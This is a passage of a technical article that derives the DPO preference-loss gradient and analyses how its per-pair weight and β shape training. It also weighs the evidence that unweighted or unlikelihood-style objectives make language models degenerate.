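# How the DPO gradient weights preference pairs, and whether the weighting prevents degeneration

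## The preference loss and the quantities in its gradient

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of completions to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one completion as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to train on such data. They reported that, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing Reddit posts and answering single questions.

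Rafailov and colleagues also attribute DPO's stability to its weighting. A DPO update raises the probability of the better completion relative to the worse one, but so would simply maximizing the ratio of the two probabilities. They say that the model degenerates under this "naive probability ratio objective", and that DPO avoids the problem through a "dynamic, per-example importance weight". In the introduction, they write that the weight "prevents" degeneration. Beside the gradient formula, they write more cautiously that their experiments "suggest the importance" of the weighting and that a version without it "can cause" the model to degenerate, and they point to two sample outputs in an appendix.

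DPO is still in use, mostly as one of several training stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, place it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes small Mistral models whose training ends with online DPO, which uses completions sampled from the current model. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, finds that image generators have settled on DPO combined with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Other recipes use reinforcement learning for the same purpose, as NVIDIA did for the "alignment teacher" in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls DPO a path to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model".

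### Log probabilities, fine-tuning and pairs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole completion y after a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Log probabilities computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. A completion of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log probability of about −69 nats. Small changes per token add up over a completion of this length. Raising each token's probability by 10%, to 0.55, adds 9.5 nats, which makes the whole completion nearly 14,000 times more probable. A log probability cannot rise above zero, but it has no lower limit.

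Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises log π(y|x) on example completions that somebody judged worth imitating. DPO normally starts with two identical copies of an SFT model. One stays frozen as the reference model, π_ref, and training changes the other, the policy π_θ with parameters θ. For one dataset, 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, no SFT model existed, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred completions. They wanted the reference model to resemble the source of the completions in the data as closely as possible.

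A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred completion y_w and a dispreferred completion y_l (w for winner, l for loser). The contrast between the two completions can carry information that y_w alone does not. Ettinger and colleagues built pairs with y_w from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and y_l from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. When they fine-tuned their own 7-billion-parameter model further on only the preferred completions, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. They conjecture that the 32-billion model's answers were weaker than the data their model had already seen, so imitating them no longer helped, but the model could still learn from the difference between a good answer and a poor one.

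### From preferences to rewards

To turn comparisons into a training signal one needs some account of how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every completion has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a labeller choosing one completion over the other depends on the gap between their scores:

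p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is logistic. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same number to both rewards does not change the probability, which depends only on the gap. The derivation of DPO uses this property. The model is an assumption about labellers, and it does not fit someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

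RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a separate reward model, a network that outputs r(x, y), by maximizing the probability of the recorded choices. It then trains the policy to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

where the average runs over completions that the policy itself samples. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over those same completions. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The positive number β is the price of each nat of departure. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having a price at all. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Sampling discrete tokens is not a differentiable operation, so developers usually optimize this objective with reinforcement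 learning, typically the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). That means running several models at once and generating text throughout training.

### The derivation of the loss

DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model and without sampling. The argument has three steps.

The first is to solve the penalized objective exactly. For a given prompt, maximizing it amounts to minimizing the average, over the policy's completions, of

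log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β

The last two terms together are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), the reference probability scaled up or down according to the reward. Over all completions these products do not sum to one. Let Z(x), the partition function, be their sum. Dividing by Z(x) turns the products into a proper probability distribution,

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

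and the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the divergence matters, and a divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide (Gibbs' inequality). So π_r is the optimal policy.

This solution was known before DPO, but it is hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens.

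The second step turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Any reward function can therefore be written in terms of its optimal policy. The expression still contains Z(x), but Z(x) depends only on the prompt.

In the third step this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain β · log Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is a probability that any trainer can compute from two language models. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable policy π_θ in place of the unknown optimum and maximize the probability of the recorded choices, which gives the DPO loss:

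L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose only two completions exist, A and B, with reference probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards 0 and 1, and let β be 0.5. Then Z is 0.6 + 0.4 · e² ≈ 3.56, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of about 0.17 and B about 0.83. The log ratio of the optimal policy to the reference, multiplied by β, is about −0.63 for A and 0.37 for B. Each value is lower than the original reward by β log Z ≈ 0.63, so this term cancels when one value is subtracted from the other, leaving exactly 1, the difference between the rewards.

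The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a neural network shares its parameters among all completions and cannot adjust one pair in isolation. The derivation identifies the policy an ideal optimizer would reach given enough data. It does not describe the path gradient steps take or what happens to text outside the pairs along the way, which limits what it can show about degeneration.

### Implicit reward, margin and β

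The term β · log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward of a completion. It is positive where training has made the completion more probable than under the reference model and negative where training has made it less probable. Dropping β · log Z(x) loses no generality, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant, exactly one has this form, provided that the reference model gives every completion nonzero probability.

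The margin, Δ, is the corresponding comparison within a pair before multiplying by β:

Δ = [ log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x) ] − [ log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) ]

Δ measures, in nats, how much more the log probability of the preferred completion has risen (or how much less it has fallen) than that of the dispreferred one since training began. The two implicit rewards differ by βΔ, and the loss on one pair is −log σ(βΔ). Lambert implements this in four lines of code, which subtract the rejected log probability from the chosen one for the policy, do the same for the reference model, subtract the second result from the first to get Δ, and apply the logistic loss to βΔ. At the start of training, Δ is zero for every pair, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the value of β.

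β entered as the price of divergence, but the DPO loss contains no divergence term, and training never measures how far the policy has drifted on text of its own. β acts only by rescaling the margin. For the policy's implicit rewards to predict a recorded choice with 90% probability, βΔ has to reach 2.2. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, that takes a margin of 22 nats; at β = 0.5, which they used for summarization, 4.4 nats suffice. This is the sense in which a large β holds the policy near the reference model and a small one, as Lambert puts it, leaves it free to deviate and to over-optimize.

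The "naive" unweighted objective maximizes log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) with the same coefficient for every pair at every step. This is equivalent to maximizing the margin Δ, because the reference model is frozen and its log probabilities are constants. DPO instead maximizes log σ(βΔ), which also increases with Δ but levels off as Δ grows. Its slope is proportional to σ(−βΔ), the weight that scales each pair's update.

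### Degeneration and likelihood displacement

Degeneration here means that a model's output collapses into repetitive or meaningless text, such as one word repeated over and over. One can detect it by reading samples from the model.

Likelihood displacement, which discussions of DPO often confuse with degeneration, is a fall in the probability of preferred completions while the preference loss improves. The loss permits this because it depends only on the margin. If the log probability of y_w falls by 5 nats and that of y_l falls by 25, the margin is 20, and at β = 0.1 the loss on the pair drops from 0.69 to 0.13. Yet the preferred completion is now about 150 times less probable than before training. Lambert illustrates the pattern with a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, in which the gap between the implicit rewards widens while the log probability of the chosen completions can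 still drift down. The log probabilities on the training pairs are enough to detect displacement, without generating any text.

A model can lose probability on y_w and still write readable text, because that probability may move to other fluent completions, though perhaps not the ones its trainers wanted. Repetition can also occur without a preference loss. *Ministral 3* reports that plain supervised fine-tuning left a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model verbose, repetitive and prone to generations that never ended, and that training it to match a larger teacher model's predictions reduced the problem. A falling curve for log π_θ(y_w|x) is therefore weak evidence of collapse, and readable samples are no evidence that preferred completions kept their probability. Rafailov and colleagues do describe the DPO gradient as increasing the likelihood of preferred completions, but they credit the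 weight with preventing degeneration.

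## The gradient derived, and what sets the weight on each pair

The DPO loss on a single preference pair, −log σ(βΔ), depends on the policy only through the margin Δ. Its gradient is the product of β, the weight σ(−βΔ), and the difference between the gradients of the two completions' log probabilities.

A gradient, written ∇_θ, collects the derivatives of a quantity with respect to every parameter of the network. It gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that quantity fastest. To lower the loss, each training step moves the parameters a short way against the loss gradient.

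### From the loss to the gradient

The derivation needs one fact about the logistic function, its derivative:

σ′(z) = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))² = σ(z) · (1 − σ(z))

and 1 − σ(z) equals σ(−z). Writing z for βΔ, the loss has the derivative

d/dz [ −log σ(z) ] = −σ′(z) / σ(z) = −(1 − σ(z)) = −σ(−z)

With respect to the margin instead of z, the derivative picks up a factor of β and becomes −β · σ(−βΔ). That leaves the derivative of the margin with respect to the parameters. The reference model's log probabilities are constants, so they drop out:

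∇_θ Δ = ∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x)

By the chain rule, the gradient on one pair is the product

∇_θ L = −β · σ(−βΔ) · [ ∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

and the gradient on a batch is the average over its pairs. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with learning rate η, a step on one pair adds η · β · σ(−βΔ) times the bracket to the parameters. The first term in the bracket pushes the log probability of y_w up and the second pushes that of y_l down.

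Rafailov and colleagues give this formula correctly in Section 4 of their paper, writing the weight as σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The derivation in their Appendix A.4 contains a misprint. It starts from a loss with the two completions swapped, and its last line has the weight σ(βΔ) where it should have σ(−βΔ). That line is not the gradient of the swapped loss either, which would have the opposite sign. Anyone who copies the appendix formula by hand would give the strongest updates to the best-learned pairs. At β = 0.1, for example, a pair with a margin of 20 nats would get a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.12. The misprint doesn't affect ordinary training runs, because software differentiates the loss automatically and the code that Rafailov and colleagues published has the completions in the right order.

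### What the bracket contains

Each gradient in the bracket is a sum of token gradients, and every token of both completions contributes. The prompt's tokens supply context, but the loss has no term for their probability. As Roitman (2026) points out in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, all the completion tokens share one scaling factor. The weight is the same across the whole pair, even when the two completions differ in only one digit.

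The bracket provides some selectivity. Where both completions open with the same words, the token gradients for those words are identical and cancel. After the first difference, the same word follows a different context in each completion, so its gradients no longer cancel exactly.

The length of the bracket, as a vector, also affects the update. Two pairs with equal weights can move the parameters by very different amounts if the gradients of the completions nearly coincide in one pair and point in different directions in the other. An experiment by Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, suggests that this matters in practice. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, first by imitation of GPT-4o's correct answers and then by DPO. Within each model size, they kept the prompts, preferred completions and training budget fixed and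 varied only the source of the dispreferred completions, all of which failed at least one unit test. Models trained with wrong answers from smaller models wrote better code than models trained with their own wrong answers. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the average success rate rose from 59.73% to 63.28% when all the wrong answers came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model instead of the original 14-billion model.

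Every pair starts with the same weight, so changing the source of wrong answers can change the first update only through the bracket. Cai and colleagues explain the result along these lines. A student's own failures tend to be near misses that share much with the correct answer. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, the wrong answer min(xs) differs from the correct one in which number it picks, while max(0, max(xs)) already picks the maximum and fails only when every number is negative. The near miss's gradient overlaps more with the correct answer's, so more of the bracket cancels. But the scores come from the end of training, when the weights had diverged too, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the bracket alone.

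### The weight as a prediction error

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(βΔ) is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the recorded label, "y_w is better than y_l". The weight is one minus this probability:

σ(−βΔ) = 1 − σ(βΔ) = 1 − p(recorded label)

This quantity is the residual in logistic regression, a method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of features. When logistic regression predicts an outcome of 1 with probability p and the outcome is 1, the step on that example is proportional to (1 − p) times the features. The step is near its maximum when the prediction is confidently wrong and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. DPO has the same form, with β times the bracket in place of the features and a label that is always 1, because the data always list the preferred completion first.

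The difference is that the features of a regression are fixed, while the bracket changes as the network trains. Cai and colleagues freeze it in order to analyse DPO mathematically. They replace the network by its linear approximation around the starting point, with a vector of coefficients v that begins at zero and a fixed vector δ for each pair, equal to the bracket at the start of training. The margin is then the product v · δ, and full-batch gradient descent follows

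v_new = v + η · β · average of [ σ(−β v · δ) · δ ]

This is logistic regression without an intercept. The approximation is most accurate early in training. Cai and colleagues derive a bound from it, and the bound's error term grows with the square of the total step size.

The residual measures how far the prediction is from the label, but the label does not record how much better y_w is. Two pairs with the same margin get the same weight, even if labellers would split 60 to 40 on one and all agree on the other. The weight also does not distinguish a pair the policy hasn't learned yet from a mislabelled pair.

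Anyone who logs the loss on a pair also has its weight. The loss L is −log p, so p = e^(−L) and

weight = 1 − e^(−L)

A pair with loss L has weight 1 − e^(−L), so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a weight of 0.5 and a loss of 0.105 to a weight of 0.1. Because this function is concave, the average weight over a dataset cannot exceed the weight at the average loss (Jensen's inequality). If the average loss on the training pairs has fallen to 0.36, their average weight is at most 0.30. It is lower when the losses are uneven, as they are when the policy has learned some pairs thoroughly and others not at all. A DPO loss curve therefore roughly shows how far the weights have shrunk, but not which pairs still have large ones.

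### Where the reference model enters

The bracket contains only gradients of the policy. The reference model appears only inside Δ, and Δ appears only in the weight. The reference model therefore affects the size of the update on a given pair but not its direction. In a batch, it also affects the direction of the combined update, because it helps determine how much each pair counts.

It follows that removing the weight removes the reference model as well. The unweighted objective has the gradient

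∇_θ [ log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

which is the bare bracket. It comes out the same whatever model serves as the reference, and the reference model's only remaining influence is that training starts from a copy of it. A comparison between DPO and the unweighted objective thus changes two things at once. The unweighted version no longer eases off on pairs it has already separated, and it also has no record of how probable the completions were before training.

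A weight does not need a reference model to shrink as the policy comes to prefer y_w. One example is σ( −β [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)] ). Averaging the log probabilities per token gives roughly the weight used in SimPO, a later variant of DPO. So if DPO stays stable where the unweighted objective fails, the reason might be the shrinking weight, the reference model, or both.

### Values of the weight

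The table lists the weight for six margins and three values of β. A negative margin means training has so far moved the pair in the wrong direction.

| Margin Δ (nats) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| −5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.000045 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.0067 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

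Every margin starts at zero, so every weight starts at 1/2, whether the reference model gets the pair right or badly wrong. DPO's update on its first batch is therefore exactly β/2 times the update of the unweighted objective, and both point in the same direction. The directions differ only as the margins become unequal. A pair first seen late in training may already have a margin well away from zero, because updates on other pairs change the shared parameters.

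From 1/2, a misordered pair's weight can at most double, since no probability exceeds 1, but a well-ordered pair's weight can fall almost to 0. DPO therefore concentrates on difficult pairs mainly by reducing the weight on easy ones. Rafailov and colleagues describe the examples as weighted "by how much higher the implicit reward model rates the dispreferred completions", but the weight is not proportional to that difference. At β = 0.1, a margin of −20 gives a weight of 0.88 and a margin of −50 gives 0.993.

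In a batch of four pairs with β = 0.1 and margins of −5, 0, 20 and 50, the weights are 0.62, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.007. The first two pairs account for 90% of the total weight and the last for about half a percent, whereas under the unweighted objective each would count for a quarter. The total also falls, from 2.0 at the start of training to 1.25. DPO's weights can all shrink together because they don't have a fixed sum, as importance weights in statistics often do, so a batch of well-learned pairs produces a small gradient.

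The weight falls to 0.1 when the policy predicts the label with 90% probability. This happens at a margin of 22 nats for β = 0.1, 4.4 for β = 0.5 and 220 for β = 0.01. If both completions have 100 tokens, the margin reaches 22 nats when each token of y_w becomes about 12% more probable and each token of y_l about 10% less probable. So with answers of this length and the default β of 0.1, a change that would be hard to notice at any single token can remove most of a pair's weight.

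### The two roles of β

In the gradient, β appears once in front of the weight and once inside it. As a factor in front, it scales the updates on all pairs equally, just as a learning rate does. Inside the weight it determines how many nats of margin it takes to change the weight by a given amount, which one can call its sharpness. The product of β and the weight, the full coefficient on the bracket, combines both:

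| Margin Δ (nats) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.0055 | 0.088 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0049 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.012 | 0.000023 |
| 50 | 0.0038 | 0.00067 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |

At the start, β = 0.5 gives the strongest push by far. At a margin of 5 nats, β = 0.1 has caught up with it, and at 50 nats the strongest push comes from β = 0.01. To find where the order changes, one differentiates the coefficient with respect to β while holding the margin fixed:

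d/dβ [ β · σ(−βΔ) ] = σ(−βΔ) · [ 1 − βΔ · σ(βΔ) ]

For a misordered pair, Δ is negative and the second bracket exceeds 1, so a larger β always strengthens the update. For a well-ordered pair, a larger β strengthens the update until βΔ reaches about 1.28, then weakens it. At a margin of 20 nats, the turning point is β = 0.064.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, describe the same pattern for SimPO. They argue that calling β a scaling factor is incomplete, because raising it both strengthens the gradient on badly misordered pairs and filters out pairs that the model already separates well. In their example, a pair whose average log probability per token is 0.5 nats higher for the preferred completion gets a gradient near zero at β = 10 and a clearly larger one at β = 5. DPO uses the same logistic function, but its filtering develops only as the margins grow during training. SimPO doesn't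 subtract a reference model's log probabilities, so its margins are already spread over positive and negative values before training begins, and β filters pairs from the first step.

Fan and colleagues use this account to explain results from an earlier method, β-DPO, which adapts β to the data. When β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 33% on pairs with a small reward gap between the completions. Over the same range, it rose from 7% to 31% on pairs with a large gap. They argue that a small β lets closely matched pairs contribute evenly, while widely separated data benefit from a stronger push on the misordered pairs and a weaker one on the rest. The results fit that explanation, but changing β changes both the size of the updates and their distribution across pairs, so we can't tell from these results which effect mattered.

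Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured how β scales the gradient. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA preference dataset, using plain SGD and the same learning rate at four values of β from 0.0005 to 0.01. Every weight starts at 1/2, so the first gradient should be proportional to β. The average gradient per parameter at the first logged step, divided by β, was constant to within about 2% across this 20-fold range.

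Kruzhilov divides the loss by β to separate the roles. The gradient becomes −σ(−βΔ) times the bracket, so β affects only how sharply the weight varies with Δ, and the learning rate alone sets the scale. The division doesn't move the minimum of the loss. With SGD, multiplying the learning rate by β should reproduce ordinary DPO exactly, and the two versions' curves matched closely in his experiments. As β approaches zero in this version, the weight on every pair approaches 1/2, and training approaches the unweighted objective with its gradient halved.

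Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW partly cancel β's scaling of the gradient. They divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so multiplying all gradients by the same constant changes little. But they do not restore the balance between pairs in a batch, so the effect of sharpness remains. Kruzhilov found that very small values of β weakened training under AdamW too.

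Two of his runs illustrate why the weight is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference model. He trained the same Qwen model on another dataset, UltraFeedback, once with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001 and once with β = 0.02 and half that learning rate. The product of β and the learning rate was the same in both runs, and the validation losses were nearly equal. The loss and the weight depend on β and the margin Δ only through βΔ, so when the two runs have the same loss on a pair, they also give it the same weight, but the margin is twice as large in the run with the smaller β. The two policies' KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about 3. Their win rates differed by about 14 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a model's answers with a baseline's.

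### Whether a large β lets the policy move further

Published advice about β is contradictory. Roitman writes that a large β requires a large margin, so the policy "moves aggressively" and may lose what it had learned, while a small β keeps it close to the reference model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a paper on iterative DPO, also warns that a large β may let the policy drift too far. But Rafailov and colleagues derived β as the weight on the penalty for diverging from the reference model, which implies that a larger β keeps the policy closer to it.

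The formula supports Rafailov and colleagues, because the margin that the policy needs to predict a label with 90% probability shrinks as β grows. The exact solution of the penalized objective leads to the same conclusion. If the reward gap between two completions is 1, the optimal policy has a margin of 1/β, which is 100 nats at β = 0.01, 10 at β = 0.1 and 2 at β = 0.5. Fan and colleagues' analysis also fits, since a larger β cuts off the updates on well-ordered pairs sooner. Roitman's guide to choosing β matches the formula and contradicts the passage quoted from a few pages earlier, since it lists 0.01 as "very aggressive" and 0.5 as "very conservative".

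Roitman also says the margin settles at around 1/(2β). That is the target in IPO, a different preference loss that penalizes the squared distance between the margin and 1/(2β). In DPO, a pair with this margin has βΔ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.38, more than three quarters of its initial value.

A policy trained with a very small β can end up closer to the reference model than one trained with a larger β, because β also scales the updates. In Kruzhilov's experiment on HelpSteer3, the final KL divergence was highest at β = 0.002, where it reached 0.83 nats per token. It was 0.54 at β = 0.01, as expected if a larger β penalizes divergence more strongly. At the smallest β, though, the policy barely moved from the reference model. Roitman also notes that with a tiny β the policy is free to move far but receives almost no gradient.

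Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model of when training stops. He supposes that a pair no longer has any noticeable effect once its coefficient β · σ(−βΔ) drops below some tolerance τ, which stands for gradient noise, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Solving for the margin at that point gives

Δ* = (1/β) · log( β/τ − 1 )

The coefficient starts at β/2. If β is less than 2τ, the coefficient is below the tolerance τ from the start, and the policy barely moves from the reference model. Above 2τ, the final margin rises with β to a maximum at β ≈ 4.6τ, then declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β. At the maximum, βΔ is about 1.28, which is also the value above which increasing β reduces the coefficient on a correctly ordered pair.

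Kruzhilov estimates τ at about 0.0006 from the position of the peak. With this value, the formula predicts that the margin at β = 0.002 is about 1.5 times the margin at β = 0.01, and the measured KL divergences have the same ratio. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because KL and margin are different quantities and τ was estimated from the same series of experiments. The model does reproduce the general shape over a denser set of β values up to 0.3, which is flat at the lowest values, then rises to a peak and has a long decline.

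The usual values of β, between 0.05 and 0.5, lie far above the peak in this experiment. In that range, a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference model. But the location of the peak depends on τ, and so on the optimizer, the learning rate and the length of training. Someone who lowers β without retuning the learning rate may see the policy move less and conclude that β works in reverse.

### Order relative to the reference model

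In DPO, a pair is "wrongly ordered" when Δ is negative, meaning that the policy assigns y_w a lower probability relative to y_l than the reference model does. The weight then exceeds 1/2, regardless of which completion is more probable under the policy.

Suppose the reference model gives y_l a log probability 20 nats higher than that of y_w, and training has reduced this gap to 5 nats. The policy is still about 150 times more likely to produce y_l than y_w. But the margin is measured relative to the reference, so it is 15 nats in favor of y_w, and the pair is correctly ranked under the loss. At β = 0.1 its weight is only 0.18, down nearly two thirds from the initial 0.5.

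Roitman's textbook works through a milder case, in which the prompt asks for an explanation of quantum entanglement for a ten-year-old. The preferred answer, about magic coins, has a log probability of −15.3 under the policy and −16.1 under the reference model. The dispreferred answer, a technical definition, has log probabilities of −12.8 and −12.5. The margin is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 nats, and with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.64 and the weight 0.47. The policy is still 12 times more likely to give the technical definition than the preferred answer, down from 37 times before training. Roitman's comment that the model barely prefers the chosen answer is therefore true only of the implicit rewards.

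If the reference model gives y_l a log-probability G nats higher than that of y_w, the policy assigns the two completions equal probability only once the margin reaches G. By then the weight has fallen to σ(−βG). For the entanglement answers, G is 3.6 and the weight at the tie would be 0.41, so training can easily reverse the ranking. For G = 20, the weight would be 0.12 and the loss on the pair would have dropped from 0.69 to 0.13, so more than 80% of the possible reduction comes before the policy ranks y_w above y_l.

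Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy can therefore differ. Reward accuracy, which trainers commonly log, is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives y_w the higher probability. Every pair could have a positive margin even if the policy gave y_l the higher probability in most of them, as long as the reference model favored y_l more strongly in those pairs.

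Whether low ranking accuracy is a fault depends on what one wants from the policy. The optimal policy under the RLHF objective can still give y_l a higher probability than y_w. It multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), so if the reference model favours y_l by G nats, the optimal policy favours y_w only if the reward gap is larger than βG. With β = 0.1 and G = 20, the required gap is 2, at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 88% of labellers would choose y_w. If only 73% would choose it, the optimal policy still favours y_l by 10 nats, which ranking accuracy counts as an error. At β = 0.5 the required gap is 10, at which practically every labeller would choose y_w.

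Raw probabilities are also a poor measure of preference because they depend on length. Each additional token multiplies a completion's probability by a factor below 1, so longer completions are usually less probable, whatever their quality. If the tokens in two answers average a log probability of −1 nat, a 200-token answer scores 100 nats lower than a 100-token one. Weighting pairs by raw probability would therefore treat nearly every long preferred answer as a serious mistake. Subtracting the reference model's log probabilities removes this length effect, so the margin reflects only what training has changed.

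Subtracting the reference model's log-ratio can also give a large weight to a pair that the policy already ranks correctly. Suppose the reference model favours y_w by 20 nats and updates on other pairs have reduced the policy's lead to 5. The policy still favours y_w by a factor of about 150, but the margin is −15 and the weight at β = 0.1 is 0.82. DPO then pushes to restore the lost lead, with well over four times the weight it gives to the pair that the policy still ranks incorrectly.

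## The evidence that unweighted training degenerates

The claim that the model degenerates without DPO's weight rests on a baseline that Rafailov and colleagues call "Unlikelihood". They took the name from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) by Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, which introduced a loss meant to make language models repeat themselves less. That loss puts less pressure on an unwanted token as the token becomes improbable, but the baseline uses a different loss whose pressure does not fade.

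### Welleck's unlikelihood loss

Welleck and colleagues set out to reduce repetition in models trained only to predict text. They trained a 16-layer network on Wikipedia articles, gave it 50-word openings and had it continue each one for 100 words, always choosing the most probable next word. About 44% of the four-word sequences in these continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. One continuation began listing languages, then repeated "Portuguese" until it ended.

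Their remedy is to name certain tokens as negative at each position, for example the words that have already occurred in the passage, and to add a loss for each of them:

−log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the negative token. The loss is zero when p is zero and grows as p approaches 1.

To see how hard this loss pushes, one has to look at the logits, the raw scores from which a language model computes its probabilities. If a_i is the logit of token i, its probability is e^(a_i) divided by the sum of e^(a_k) over the whole vocabulary. Raising a token's own logit slightly changes its probability at the rate p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to the logit is

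p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

Gradient descent therefore lowers the negative token's logit in proportion to the token's probability, p. The logit drops sharply if p is 0.9 and hardly at all if p is 0.001. Ordinary training on the correct next word already lowers every other logit in this way, so the extra term amounts to penalizing the negative token more heavily than the rest.

Adding the loss throughout training cut the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44% to 28%. Welleck and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for another 1,500 updates. In half of them, they had the model write its own continuations and penalized the words that formed repeats. The share dropped to 6%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model, on its own continuations, and its repetition fell from 51% to 4%.

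*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) objects that unlikelihood training with preceding words as negatives can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens. Welleck and colleagues' own gradient formula supports this objection. If the added loss has a coefficient of 1 and a single negative token holds more than half of the probability, the update raises every other token. In *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, Tuan and Wang (2024) suggest that one reason language breaks easily after unlikelihood training is a factor of 1/(1 − p) in the gradient, which grows without limit as p approaches 1. But that factor multiplies the gradient of p, which contains p(1 − p), so the size of the gradient on the token's logit never exceeds 1.

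### How the DPO paper's baseline differs

Rafailov and colleagues' baseline maximizes

log π_θ(y_w|x) − α · log π_θ(y_l|x)

with a coefficient α between 0 and 1. They describe it as simply maximizing one log probability while minimizing the other. The term for the dispreferred completion is thus log p itself, where Welleck and colleagues have −log(1 − p). For a single token, the derivative of log p with respect to the token's logit is 1 − p. The two losses agree at p = 0.5 and move apart from there:

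| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from −log(1 − p) | Push from log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

Once a token's probability is down to 1%, Welleck and colleagues' loss can fall by only another 0.01 nats. But log p has no minimum, and it falls by 4.6 nats when the probability drops from 1% to 0.01%, then by another 4.6 for every further factor of 100. Gradient ascent, which some developers use to make a model forget text, minimizes log p alone.

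The preferred completion does not stop the push. Suppose y_w and y_l share their opening words and then differ in one token. Both tokens compete in the same distribution, so the sum over the vocabulary cancels and

log p_w − log p_l = a_w − a_l

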